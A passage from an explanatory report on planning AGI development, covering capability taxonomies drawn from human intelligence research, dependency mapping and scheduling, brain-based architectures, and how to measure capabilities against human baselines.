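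$$x_i = \lambda_i F + e_i$$

Here $F$ is the person's level on the factor, $\lambda_i$ (lambda) is the test's *loading*, or how strongly the score depends on the factor, and $e_i$ is the part of the score specific to that test, including luck. If scores and factors are standardized, the correlation between two tests that share only this factor is the product of their loadings.

A single factor can't explain the correlations in the table. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary and history give the right correlation between them, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For mental rotation and paper folding to correlate at 0.32 with vocabulary and history, each must have a loading of 0.4. But then the two shape tests would correlate at only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and their correlation in the table is 0.64.

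Two factors fit the correlations exactly, one behind the vocabulary and history tests and the other behind the shape tests. Each test has a loading of 0.8 on its factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.5, so tests in different groups correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. An analyst might name the factors "knowledge" and "visual processing", but those names are an interpretation, because the arithmetic only groups the tests. Real data never fit this neatly, so analysts must also decide how many factors to keep.

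When several factors correlate with one another, analysts can repeat the procedure on the factors and look for a more general one above them. This is how Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three psychologists, comes to have three levels. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew. It has Spearman's general factor *g* at the top and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Between them are 16 broad abilities:

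- fluid reasoning, general knowledge, specialised knowledge, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing
- short-term memory, and long-term storage and retrieval
- visual, auditory, smell, touch and kinaesthetic abilities
- processing speed, reaction time, psychomotor speed and psychomotor ability

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, adapted this theory to machines, with McGrew as a co-author. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of their cognitive skills, and they divide those skills into ten domains:

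| Domain | What it covers |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, comprehension, composition, English usage |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, theory of mind, planning, inferring unstated rules |
| Working memory | Holding and altering text, sounds and images in mind |
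| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new associations, stories and exact sequences |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas fluently, recalling facts without inventing them |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting, moving a pointer |

Each narrow ability comes with sample questions. In one for theory of mind, Mary carries a can of crisps to the supermarket till. There is mould inside the can, and the test-taker has to say whether she is likely to know about it.

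CHC theory alone doesn't determine the ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped smell, touch and motor skill because they wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. They left out specialised professional knowledge because their standard for AGI is an educated person, not an economy. They also made memory storage and retrieval separate domains, although McGrew's list of 16 abilities combines them. Aguilera Briones distinguishes the theory's independent origin from the later choices about how to adapt and weight the tests for AI.

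*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory to choose its domains, but it adds a sensory and motor domain that counts for half of the generality score. A system with perfect reasoning but no sensory or motor ability would therefore score 50 percent, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't deduct anything for its lack of a body.

### Ten faculties from cognitive science

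Burnell and colleagues draw on a wider range of evidence, including controlled experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Some people with amnesia, for instance, can retain new skills but not new facts, which is evidence that the two kinds of learning depend on different processes. This argument can be made without knowing whether people who learn skills well also tend to learn facts well.

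They list eight basic faculties:

- *Perception* covers vision, hearing and text.
- *Generation* covers text, speech, movement, operating a computer and internal thought.
- *Attention* is focusing on what matters while staying alert to changes.
- *Learning* is acquiring knowledge and skills, for example by watching, practising or receiving rewards.
- *Memory* is keeping information over time, and includes discarding what is out of date.
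- *Reasoning* includes deduction, induction, analogy, and inferring the best explanation.
- *Metacognition* is knowing one's limits, judging how likely one is to be right, and correcting mistakes.
- *Executive functions* include setting goals, planning, suppressing habits and working memory.

Two composite faculties, *problem solving* and *social cognition*, combine the others. To solve a practical problem, for example, a system has to perceive it, recall relevant facts, divide it into subgoals, plan, and carry out the plan. Burnell and colleagues list these composites separately because a system could do well on isolated tests and still fail to use its abilities together.

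Social cognition includes persuasion and deception, which Burnell and colleagues mark as potentially harmful. A team should test for deception but need not try to build it. A plan should therefore list the capabilities to measure separately from those to develop, and the first list can be longer.

The list does not include creativity as a separate capability. Judging whether something is creative is subjective, and Burnell and colleagues think its components, such as flexible thinking and world knowledge, already appear under other capabilities.

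### Where the lists differ

| | Laird and Wray, as amended | 2009 workshop | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes, in four domains | Yes |
| Reasoning | Yes, as deliberation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning | Yes | Yes | Mostly within memory storage | Yes |
| Perception | Only knowledge specific to each sense | All five senses | Vision and hearing | Vision, hearing and text |
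| Movement | No | Yes | Only moving a pointer | Yes, within generation |
| Motivation | No | Yes | No | Goal setting only |
| Metacognition | Yes | Self-awareness and self-control | No separate entry | Yes |
| Social cognition | Other agents are part of the environment | Yes, in several areas | Theory of mind | Yes |
| Speed | Only the ability to limit deliberation | No | Yes | Measured separately |

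Whether movement belongs on the list depends largely on whether the planner intends the AGI to have a body. The workshop's participants had robots and virtual characters in mind, so they included movement. Burnell and colleagues treat control of a robot's limbs as one more kind of output, alongside text and speech.

The workshop list is the only one with motivation as a full area. Intelligence tests tell us little about motivation, because the examiner tells the person what to do and mostly records how well they do it. Aguilera Briones notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out autonomous agency and don't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. A team that wants a machine to work alone for a month would have to add to their list in this area. Burnell and colleagues cover the ability to set and keep a goal, but they treat a system's tendencies, such as its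 willingness to take risks, as separate from its capabilities.

Metacognition and social cognition are missing from McGrew's 16 broad abilities, which helps explain why the Hendrycks list covers them so briefly. Theory of mind appears there as one of five kinds of reasoning. That looks like too little coverage for a system that has to negotiate with a supplier or know when to ask for help.

Factor analysis picks out speed, by contrast, because people differ in mental speed and tests of it correlate. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is partly cognitive but point out that a machine's speed also depends on its hardware and network. They would measure it across all ten faculties instead of making it an eleventh. This seems the better choice for a planner, since faster chips could raise the speed score of a system that had learned nothing new.

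### Testing one item: lasting memory

A planner can check a list of capabilities by asking whether each item is necessary, whether the items are distinct, whether each describes what the system does rather than how it does it, and whether the list as a whole is sufficient. Lasting memory, the ability to keep and use what one learns on the job, is a useful item to check this way. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) zero for long-term memory storage, although GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics.

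A planner can test whether lasting memory is necessary by looking for a general intelligence that lacks it. People with severe amnesia come close. Some reason and converse well, and few people would deny that they have general intelligence, but most could not hold an ordinary job unaided. A system needs lasting memory for long projects and for learning a trade, but the requirement is harder to justify if the target is only good reasoning.

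Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that cannot retain new information between sessions can count as generally intelligent. He objects to a flat checklist on which scores of 90 percent for speed and zero for memory storage still contribute nine points toward a total of 100. If a capability is necessary, success on other capabilities should not make up for its absence.

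Sufficiency has to be judged for the list as a whole, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. Suppose an office assistant passes all the storage tests in the Hendrycks list. It remembers yesterday's story, the grocery list and the steps for formatting a balance sheet. It could still send a contract to a client's old address because it never discards outdated information, or forget to send it because nothing prompts it on the right day. Burnell and colleagues count both discarding outdated information and remembering to act at a particular time as part of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues test something close to the second, whether a system applies a user's preferences unprompted.

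Nobody has shown that any of these lists is sufficient. Laird and Wray present their requirements as necessary but assume the list is incomplete. Burnell and colleagues call their list a hypothesis and say that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to performance in real work. Aguilera Briones notes that covering many domains, as the Hendrycks list does, doesn't guarantee that a system will cope with unfamiliar conditions within any of them.

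Distinctness is harder to judge because memory and learning depend heavily on each other. Burnell and colleagues define learning as acquiring knowledge and memory as keeping it. They admit that the two may be hard to test separately, but describe failures specific to each. A system fails at learning if it can recall old facts but can't take in a correction, and at memory if it takes in the correction but loses it a week later.

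Storage and retrieval overlap in a similar way. The only practical way to find out whether a system has stored a name is to ask for it, so a test of storage is also a test of retrieval. Retrieval can be tested on its own, though. GPT-4 and GPT-5 could quickly retrieve much of what they had absorbed in training even though they stored nothing new. Since a machine can have the second ability without the first, the two deserve separate entries.

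If items on the list overlap, one weakness can lower several scores and so count more than once in the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises Hendrycks and colleagues for averaging their ten domains, since an average implicitly treats abilities as independent.

The last question is whether the item describes what the system does. "Long-term memory" partly names a mechanism in the brain, so Burnell and colleagues avoid the usual division into short-term and long-term memory. They would measure how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately, by whatever means. A system that saves notes and consults them the next day could pass. Reynolds regards such external aids as faking persistence, but that objection matters to a planner only if a system with notes can't do something that it could do with a better memory, such as improve a skill through practice.

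Laird and Wray's requirements do less well at separating what a system can do from how it is built. The requirement to learn while working might exclude an architecture that stored the day's experience and learned from it overnight, even if its performance the next morning was excellent. The requirement for a symbol system more clearly prescribes part of the design. That may be reasonable in a specification for people designing architectures, but it could rule out a machine that does everything people do without one.

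A planner could write the item as follows: "A month later, the system can still use facts, procedures and corrections from its work, and when these change, it acts on the latest version." The month is arbitrary, and the wording does not require a particular method.

### Whether human abilities describe machines

Factor analysis describes how people differ, and it isn't obvious that the same factors describe machines. An ability that all adults have to the same degree produces no differences in scores, so it can't produce a factor. If everyone can recognise a chair from any angle, a test of chair recognition will correlate with nothing, and an analyst will drop it. Yet recognising everyday objects was hard for machines for decades.

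The groupings may not carry over to AI either. Reading and writing form one ability in people, and an adult who writes good essays can nearly always find the missing letter in "do_r". Hendrycks and colleagues report that GPT-4 got full marks for writing and zero for recognising letters. They attribute this kind of failure to the model handling text in chunks that often contain several letters. Inferring the rest of GPT-4's reading and writing ability from its essays, as one can often do with people, would have given the wrong result.

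Hendrycks and colleagues use a human model because, they say, people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also test narrow abilities one at a time, partly because a machine might pass a broad task by compensating for a missing ability. Separate tests answer much of the objection, because if letter recognition and essay writing each have their own test, it matters little that the two go together in people. The human groupings then mainly affect how the scores add up to a total.

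Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to machines and that machines have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. Their list already adjusts for one difference by giving text perception its own entry, because language models receive text directly while people take it in through their eyes or fingers. They offer the taxonomy as a starting point that researchers will revise.

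The objection holds against treating the list as a description of the machine's parts. It is much weaker against using the list as a checklist, because a team that has promised the full range of human cognition must test human abilities however its machine is built. But the century of evidence for CHC theory comes from people, so it doesn't show that a machine with full marks in all ten domains could do what a person with the same marks can do.

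Lists from cognitive science are somewhat less likely to miss processes that everyone shares, since experiments can reveal them. They still begin with the human mind, though, so a planner using either kind of list should add whatever people do so easily that nobody thought to test it. Aguilera Briones points out that the Hendrycks list has the advantage of taking its domains from an existing theory. A company can't quietly remove a domain after its system does badly there.

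### When a system meets only part of the list

Each new capability can interfere with those a system already has, so Laird and Wray's warning about partial designs applies to measuring progress by counting capabilities. A system with seven of the ten capabilities on a list is not necessarily 70 percent finished.

A system can meet two of their requirements, using large bodies of knowledge and being able to deliberate briefly, at different times without ever meeting both together. Suppose an architecture searches all its stored facts before it acts. With 10,000 facts, the search takes one second, and the system passes its tests of quick response. The team then enlarges the store to 10 million facts. If search time grows in proportion, each decision takes 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. The team could limit the search, but then the system may miss the fact it needs.

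Lasting memory can cause the same trouble in a neural network, which holds its knowledge in millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers who teach it new facts by changing those numbers may damage what it already knew, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Storing notes outside the network leaves the old abilities intact, but notes may not be enough for a skill such as pouring from an unfamiliar pot. The team can't use the system's high scores in mathematics to tell which approach will work.

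Adams and colleagues left this problem to individual research groups. They instead took on another of Laird and Wray's challenges, which was to find tasks and environments with all eight characteristics, so that a system has to face all the requirements together.

A team can reduce the risk by repeating every earlier test whenever it adds a capability, and by trying tasks that need many capabilities at once well before any of them is finished. The household robot might spend a week in a new home while its vision and speech are still poor. Its score would be low, but the trial could expose a conflict between learning and acting quickly while the design is still easy to change. A design that has gained several capabilities without losing old ones is also more promising than one with the same score that nobody has tried to extend.

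## Mapping functions and their dependencies

A team can turn its capability list into a functional map to work out what to build first, since the list alone doesn't give an order. The team splits each capability into functions, assigns each function to a component, and marks which parts must be working before it can start on others.

A system with lasting memory must identify what is worth keeping, store it, find it when needed, and replace it when it goes out of date. In an office assistant, a language model might identify what to keep and replace, a database might store it, and a search program might find it. Memory then depends on three components, and the language model also supports other capabilities, such as writing emails. The order of work follows fairly directly from the dependencies between these functions. The assistant must be able to store a client's address before the team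 can test whether it finds that address, and it must be able to find both the old and new addresses before the team can test whether it prefers the new one.

An arrow on such a map can mean that one part sends information to another, or that the team has to finish one part before starting another. The two meanings are easy to confuse. When the household robot pours coffee, vision and movement send information to each other. But if each had to be finished before the other, the team could never start.

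### How dependencies set the schedule

Suppose a team plans to build six capabilities and has enough people to work on several at once. The durations are invented. "Self-directed learning" here means the system works out what it needs to learn, then learns it.

| Capability | Months of work | Needs first | Earliest start (month) | Earliest finish (month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 6 | Nothing | 0 | 6 |
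| Working memory | 4 | Nothing | 0 | 4 |
| Language | 8 | Perception and working memory | 6 | 14 |
| Long-term memory | 6 | Working memory | 4 | 10 |
| Planning | 5 | Language and long-term memory | 14 | 19 |
| Self-directed learning | 7 | Planning | 19 | 26 |

Work on each capability can start once all its prerequisites are ready. The longest chain of dependencies runs from perception through language and planning to self-directed learning, and takes 6 + 8 + 5 + 7 = 26 months. The project can't finish sooner unless the team shortens a step in this chain, which engineers call the critical path.

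Long-term memory is not on the critical path. It is ready in month 10, but planning cannot start until language is ready in month 14, so long-term memory can be up to four months late without delaying the project. If it is five months late, the project takes 27 months.

Now suppose language doesn't need perception. Language can then start in month 4, as soon as working memory is ready, and the longest chain becomes 4 + 8 + 5 + 7 = 24 months. Removing that one arrow saves two months and reduces the spare time for long-term memory from four months to two.

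A team that can work on only one capability at a time needs 36 months regardless of how the capabilities depend on each other. But the dependencies limit the order of work, and in the original plan only five of the 720 possible orders for the six capabilities satisfy them.

Nobody can estimate research times this precisely, and using averages makes the forecast too short. If long-term memory is equally likely to take 6 months or 16, its average is 11, and a planner who puts 11 in the table will forecast 27 months for the whole project. But the project takes 26 months if memory takes 6 and 32 if it takes 16, which averages 29. Finishing memory early saves only one month because planning still has to wait for language, while finishing it late delays everything that depends on it.

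### Taking the map from the brain

One way to map these functions is to copy how the brain organizes them. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit, has promoted this approach since 2015. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), its chair, Hiroshi Yamakawa, argued that general intelligence comes from many interconnected features produced by learning, which people can't separate by hand. But he said engineers can separate a design based on the brain's structure into usable parts.

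Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, describes how this would work. Few people know both neuroscience and software well enough to design a whole artificial brain, so he divides the job. People who know neuroscience compile a *brain reference architecture*, a standardised description of the brain for engineers. Programmers then build from it without having to read the neuroscience themselves. The reference architecture has two layers:

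- The *brain information flow* describes anatomy. It is a graph whose nodes are brain circuits and whose arrows are the bundles of nerve fibres that carry signals from one circuit to another.
- A *hypothetical component diagram* describes what the circuits might compute. It assigns a function to each one and a meaning to each signal, in the same notation that software engineers use for ordinary programs.

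The smallest unit in either layer is normally a uniform circuit, Yamakawa's term for a group of neurons of the same type in one area. He thinks a map of whole organs, such as the hippocampus, would be too coarse to reproduce behaviour, while one that included the chemistry inside each neuron would be too complicated to design and take too much computing power to run.

Yamakawa's main example is the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that many researchers believe learn from reward. A common algorithm for such learning has one part that estimates how good each possible action is and another that calculates the *temporal-difference error*, roughly how much better or worse things are turning out than expected. The system uses the error to correct its estimates. He assigns the estimating to one part of the striatum and the error calculation to a region called the SNc. The SNc sends out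 dopamine, so on this map the dopamine signal carries the error. A programmer can build both components from the diagram without knowing where the corresponding brain regions are.

Researchers know how few brain regions work in this much detail. The traditional approach is to look for neural activity that tracks something outside the brain, such as the animal's position, and it works badly for regions where activity mixes many kinds of information. Yamakawa therefore proposes to start from anatomy, which is available for nearly the whole brain, at least in rodents. His Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition (SCID) method has three steps:

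1. Researchers choose a region, record its connections, and decide what it does overall. They also check that some arrangement of components could turn its inputs into its outputs.
2. They divide the overall function among the region's circuits in as many ways as they can think of, following the known connections.
3. They reject the divisions that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development.

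The method's first result was to identify where the brain carries out path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own movements. But the same wiring can support more than one function, so several diagrams may remain after the last step. Yamakawa accepts this and would register contradictory diagrams side by side if each meets a minimum standard, which leaves the programmer to choose between them. The method also assumes that one can analyse a brain like a designed object. Yamakawa concedes that this might not work, but argues that evolution has often fitted the brain's mechanisms to a purpose.

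### Building from the brain map

The arrows in the brain information flow show where signals go, but many of them form loops, so they don't show which component to build first. Yamakawa handles this with *stub-driven development*. The programmers first build the whole system out of stubs, which are simple components that follow fixed rules. They then replace the stubs one at a time with components that learn, checking that the system still behaves as the diagram requires. In the six-capability plan, a stub for perception might be a hand-typed description of the scene. The team could then start on language before the real vision system was finished, although it would have to test the two together later.

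A system built for one task may still be useless for another. Yamakawa's solution is *merge development*, in which teams combine programs written for different tasks. Suppose one team writes a program that navigates a building and another writes one that remembers where people left things. If the teams worked separately, nobody could easily tell which parts of the programs do the same job. If both teams followed the brain map, each program has a component labelled with the same hippocampal circuit. The teams can then keep the component that is more faithful to the brain or write a new one with the advantages of both. This is probably the best argument for a shared map, though it would apply just as well to a map that wasn't based on the brain.

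To keep the software consistent with the brain, Yamakawa wants reviewers to compare the reference architecture with published neuroscience, and then compare the software with the reference architecture. They might also disable part of a program to see whether it fails in the same way as a person with the corresponding brain injury.

The Initiative judges systems by whether they are functionally general, biologically plausible and computationally simple. These aims can conflict, since a crude shortcut may be simpler than anything the brain does. The winning entry at the Initiative's 2018 hackathon did five of six tasks. This was encouraging, but the test of generality was far too small to support many conclusions about a whole brain.

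Yamakawa's roadmap to AGI has four milestones:

1. A brain information flow for almost the whole brain.
2. Component diagrams that cover almost the whole brain.
3. Integrated software that covers almost the whole brain.
4. A situation in which researchers can search for AGI by running and testing that software in a virtual environment, while neuroscience keeps updating the constraints.

According to the University of Tokyo's press release about the method, *脳を参考としてヒトのような汎用人工知能を開発する方法論を標準化* (2021), the work after the first integrated software would mainly be merging modules from different projects and tuning them.

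None of the four milestones specifies anything the system must be able to do, so a team could reach them all and have software with the right parts but no general intelligence. Yamakawa admits that something may still be missing when all the parts seem to work together, and expects that what is missing will then become clear. His roadmap therefore has the more modest aim of building a good starting point for finding AGI, rather than AGI itself.

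### Progress since 2021

Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2023), in *Technology roadmap toward the completion of whole-brain architecture with BRA-driven development*, followed with a roadmap for the technology needed to complete the approach. The original plan's first milestone, compiling the brain information flow, has turned out to be a great deal of work. KAKEN's *Analysis of Behavior Change Using Brain Reference Architecture* (2022), a progress report on a grant that runs until March 2027, describes doing this by hand as too laborious. The researchers were looking for faster methods, such as extracting connections from the diagrams in scientific papers. Three years after the original plan, Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa (2024), in *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain*, proposed a separate roadmap just for automating this job.

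The software has been difficult too. In *A whole brain probabilistic generative model*, Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues (2022) propose building every component from one family of statistical models so that the whole system can learn together. Earlier prototypes of this kind ran on real robots, which learned words for objects from people and learned to use objects through experience. However, the main prototype was based on a much simpler hypothesis, that each of three brain regions learns in a different way, and its builders did not use the reference architecture directly. Taniguchi and colleagues call matching their models to the reference architecture one of their most significant challenges.

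In 2025, Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues acknowledged in *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)* that the approach struggles to produce large-scale systems. They proposed a framework to guide developers from design to evaluation. In 2017, people at the Initiative expected human-level AGI in 2030 on average, and *The Future of AI*, from the Embassy of Japan in Bulgaria, gives 2030 as the Initiative's target for completing it. The mapping was still unfinished in 2024, so the brain-based route looks very unlikely to produce human-level AGI by 2030.

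A brain map also starts from anatomy, while a planner starts from a list of things the system must do. In *Comprehensive technology map to define reaching human-level AI*, Yamakawa and Matsuo (2023) try to connect a list to a map. They argue that nobody can fully define the tasks AGI must perform, so a list of tasks can't serve as a sufficient condition for completing it. They instead take a list of work abilities from the consulting firm McKinsey and assign each ability to processes in a *world model*, a system's internal picture of how the world works. Some of these processes handle information in general, and others concern "entification", roughly, dividing the world into distinct things. They believe that implementing every process on the map could, in principle, produce human-level AI.

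The map gives the team a finite amount of work and a reason for each component. But it is sufficient only if McKinsey's list is complete and a system with every process on it can make those processes work together.

### Built-in skills, learned skills and partial orders

A planner can also build the map around what the system should learn and when. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) proposes a plan of this type that concentrates on communication and learning. The learner operates in a simple artificial world made entirely of language. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016) describes the plan as one of the more complete frameworks of its time.

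Rosa and Feyereisl, who worked at the Czech company GoodAI, have a similar but broader plan that adds vision to the artificial world and also covers the machine's architecture. The two plans therefore differ on one arrow in the six-capability example. A learner in a text-only world can start on language without perception, as in the 24-month version, whereas GoodAI wanted to teach language together with a visible world.

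Rosa and Feyereisl think of intelligence as a search for solutions, and of a skill as anything that narrows the search. They compare an untrained system with a newborn child told to get to the airport. The child would almost never find the right sequence of movements by chance. If she first learns to crawl, then to walk and to open doors, the remaining problem is small enough to solve. The same skills will help her with other goals that her parents haven't thought of yet.

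Engineers can hard-code skills, called *intrinsic*, or teach them, called *learned*. GoodAI's plan has a few very general intrinsic skills, such as learning gradually and reusing old skills in new ones. Each extra intrinsic skill saves teaching time but may make the system less adaptable. The plan has an architecture roadmap for intrinsic skills and a curriculum roadmap for learned ones.

Both roadmaps are *partially ordered*, meaning that some skills must come before others while the rest can come in any order. In the six-capability plan, working memory must come before language, but perception and long-term memory have no required order. A full ranking would force the team to choose between them for no reason. The participants in the 2009 workshop had declined to put their areas in order at all. GoodAI took its order from the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of how children develop, and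 summarised the whole journey in five stages:

| Stage | State of the system |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has written any code. |
| 1 | It has a few general intrinsic skills and has learned nothing. |
| 2 | It has learned simple general skills, including a simple language, from a teacher who corrects it through a direct error signal. It explores little. |
| 3 | It has complex and specialised skills, takes most of its instructions and feedback through language, and explores efficiently on its own. |
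| 4 | It can work toward any goal and does as many tasks as most people do, at least as accurately. It keeps improving itself. |

A team needs more detail than this to know when it has passed a stage. "Simple general skills" could mean ten skills or a thousand, and GoodAI intended the curriculum to supply the actual tasks. The company has not built a Stage 4 system.

The order matters more in this plan than in an ordinary engineering schedule because a solution counts only if it builds on earlier skills. By that standard, chess remained an open problem even after computers had beaten the world champion, because those programs could not use anything they had learned elsewhere. This rule makes the work harder to share. GoodAI wanted to hand individual problems to outside researchers, but Rosa and Feyereisl realised that an outsider might need a copy of the current system before starting. They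 also worried that solutions from different groups might not fit together, a problem Yamakawa hoped to solve with shared labels from the brain.

GoodAI lists several other weaknesses in its plan. Teaching in a fixed order can hide better solutions. A child who can walk will walk everywhere, and so may never discover a better way to travel. GoodAI also saw an advantage in this tendency, because a system that reuses familiar skills is less likely to invent a harmful strategy. The curriculum could also need more human supervision than the company could provide. The plan largely removes the teacher's error signal by Stage 3, and nobody could guarantee that the system would keep working properly without it.

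### Large language models without a map

Large language models are the obvious objection to mapping functions and their dependencies. Their developers trained them mainly to predict text, and the models learned to translate, write programs, answer exam questions and explain jokes. The developers didn't have to map how these skills depend on each other or teach them in order.

Yuuji Ichisugi, one of the first speakers at the study group that preceded the Initiative, acknowledged much of this in slides for AIST, a Japanese national research institute. Looking back over ten years, he wrote that self-described brain-inspired AI had failed to take off, while techniques that look nothing like the brain had succeeded, including the Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. He suggested that the people building brain-inspired systems may not have understood both the brain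 and AI deeply enough. That could be true, but it is hard to test because the same explanation could be given for any failure.

The models' mistakes also count against curricula based on child development. GPT-4, for instance, wrote well despite failing the letter-recognition tests of Hendrycks and colleagues. A planner following Piaget or a primary school curriculum would have made letter recognition a prerequisite for writing essays, but GPT-4 did not need it. Likewise, models trained only on text became fluent without seeing anything, so the dependence of language on perception was at least much weaker than it appears in a child. A team that had waited for vision before starting on language would have delayed its work unnecessarily.

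Supporters of maps can reply that a map still helps to find what is missing. Taniguchi and colleagues hope that neuroscientists will be able to compare a model with the brain and tell engineers what it lacks. In slides from December 2024, again for AIST, Ichisugi says he thinks language models are poor at acquiring logical rules, can keep their internal state only as text, can't directly represent a sensory image that words don't capture, and have trouble continually gaining knowledge from conversation and reading. He believes that work on brain-like AGI will reveal what causes these weaknesses and how to fix them.

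Later results have weakened part of his case. He dismissed longer thinking time as piling up inaccurate inferences, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, which can reason at length before answering, full marks in mathematics. However, they also gave it zero for memory storage, which supports his point about continual learning. Training without a functional map had left out a function that any map of the human mind would include.

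However, Hendrycks and colleagues found that gap with a list and a set of tests, without needing a brain map or an order of learning. A map becomes useful when someone has to fix the problem. Suppose the office assistant sends a contract to a client's old address. It may never have saved the new address, it may have saved it but failed to find it, or it may have found both and picked the wrong one. The team can check each function in turn and repair the component responsible. They could not tell from a low "memory" score alone whether to work on the database, the search program or the model. A map drawn by engineers is enough for this purpose, and there is little evidence so far that one copied from the brain works better.

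The schedule also depends on the missing functions. If a single training run in the six-capability plan produced perception, working memory and language together in eight months, language would be ready in month 8 instead of month 14, but the project would still take 26 months. Long-term memory needs working memory, which would arrive only at the end of the run, so long-term memory would finish in month 14 and planning would start no earlier than before. Long-term memory would also lose its four spare months, so any delay to it would delay the whole project. The team could instead develop long-term memory from the start on an older model that stands in for the new one, much like one of Yamakawa's stubs. If that work carried over to the new model, planning could begin in month 8 and the project would take 20 months.

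## Measuring capabilities and setting thresholds

The six-capability schedule works only if the team can tell when each capability is finished, so each one needs a test and a pass mark. Both are easy to get wrong, because the same system can look half finished or nearly complete depending on whom the testers compare it with and how they add up its scores.

Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage procedure. Testers first give the system a broad range of tasks for each of the ten faculties, then give the same tasks to a large sample of people. Finally, they calculate the share of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. These shares form the system's cognitive profile.

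### Choosing tasks and keeping them private

A good task depends on one capability and as little else as possible, so that when a model fails, the team knows what to fix. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes a test that mixed two capabilities. Models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test that involves completing patterns of shapes. When given the same problems as written descriptions, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The models could reason about the patterns well enough but had trouble seeing them. A team with only the picture version would have tried to improve the models' reasoning instead of their perception.

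A system can also use a strong ability to compensate for a missing one, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". An office assistant that can process very long texts may seem to remember Monday's instructions on Friday because the whole week's conversation is still in its input. This takes more computation as the conversation grows, and it fails when the work lasts for months. To test lasting memory, the tester has to close the session, wait, and ask again in a new one.

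Few tasks isolate a capability perfectly. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory. Pairs of tasks that differ in one respect, like the two versions of Raven's test, avoid much of this problem. Burnell and colleagues also want each faculty tested in several formats, such as multiple choice and open answers, because the format can raise or lower a score. They want some tasks to be easy for people and hard for machines.

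The tasks should also be private, because developers train models on so much internet text that it may include the answers to any published test. Hendrycks and colleagues add that companies sometimes train on material very close to the test. They suggest rewording the questions, or writing similar new ones, to see whether the score drops. If a hypothetical system scores 92 percent on the published questions and 71 percent on reworded ones, the second score is the better estimate of its ability.

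Keeping test questions private prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. The risk of exposure also grows with each use, because a company could in principle record the questions whenever testers run the test on its own servers.

A team can't simply collect existing tests. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests for other abilities are fully public. A capability profile built from existing tests would be most detailed where models are already strong.

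### Testing people under the same conditions

For the human baseline, Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). They want a wide range of people, but they set this minimum because they also want to know how a system will cope with real situations, which often require skills that people develop through schooling. Participants should get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the system.

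One of the larger recent human baselines comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, whose goals players must discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation recruited about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. If each person attended one session, the session fees totaled about $57,500, a small fraction of the cost of developing a large model.

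For each level of a game, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Because it excludes players who gave up, it is probably a somewhat higher standard than the typical member of the public would meet. Readers can't tell this from the phrase "human baseline" alone.

### Turning answers into a position on the human scale

Suppose 1,000 adults take the memory tasks and the office assistant outscores 620 of them. It is then at the 62nd percentile for memory. The remaining problem is how to score each test-taker. Counting correct answers is simplest, but it gives an easy question the same weight as a hard one. Burnell and colleagues suggest that *item response theory* might do better. This is a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker together. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer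 is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50 percent. The number $a$ is the question's *discrimination*, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. With $a = 1$, two questions give these results:

| Ability | Easy question ($b = -1$) | Hard question ($b = 2$) |
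|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | 99% | 88% |

The easy question barely separates an ability of 2 from one of 4, while the hard question separates them well, so a test needs questions close to the test-taker's level. The method can also put systems on one scale when they answered different questions, provided the two sets have enough questions or test-takers in common. It also helps expose bad questions, because the estimate of $a$ comes out near zero when strong test-takers do no better than weak ones.

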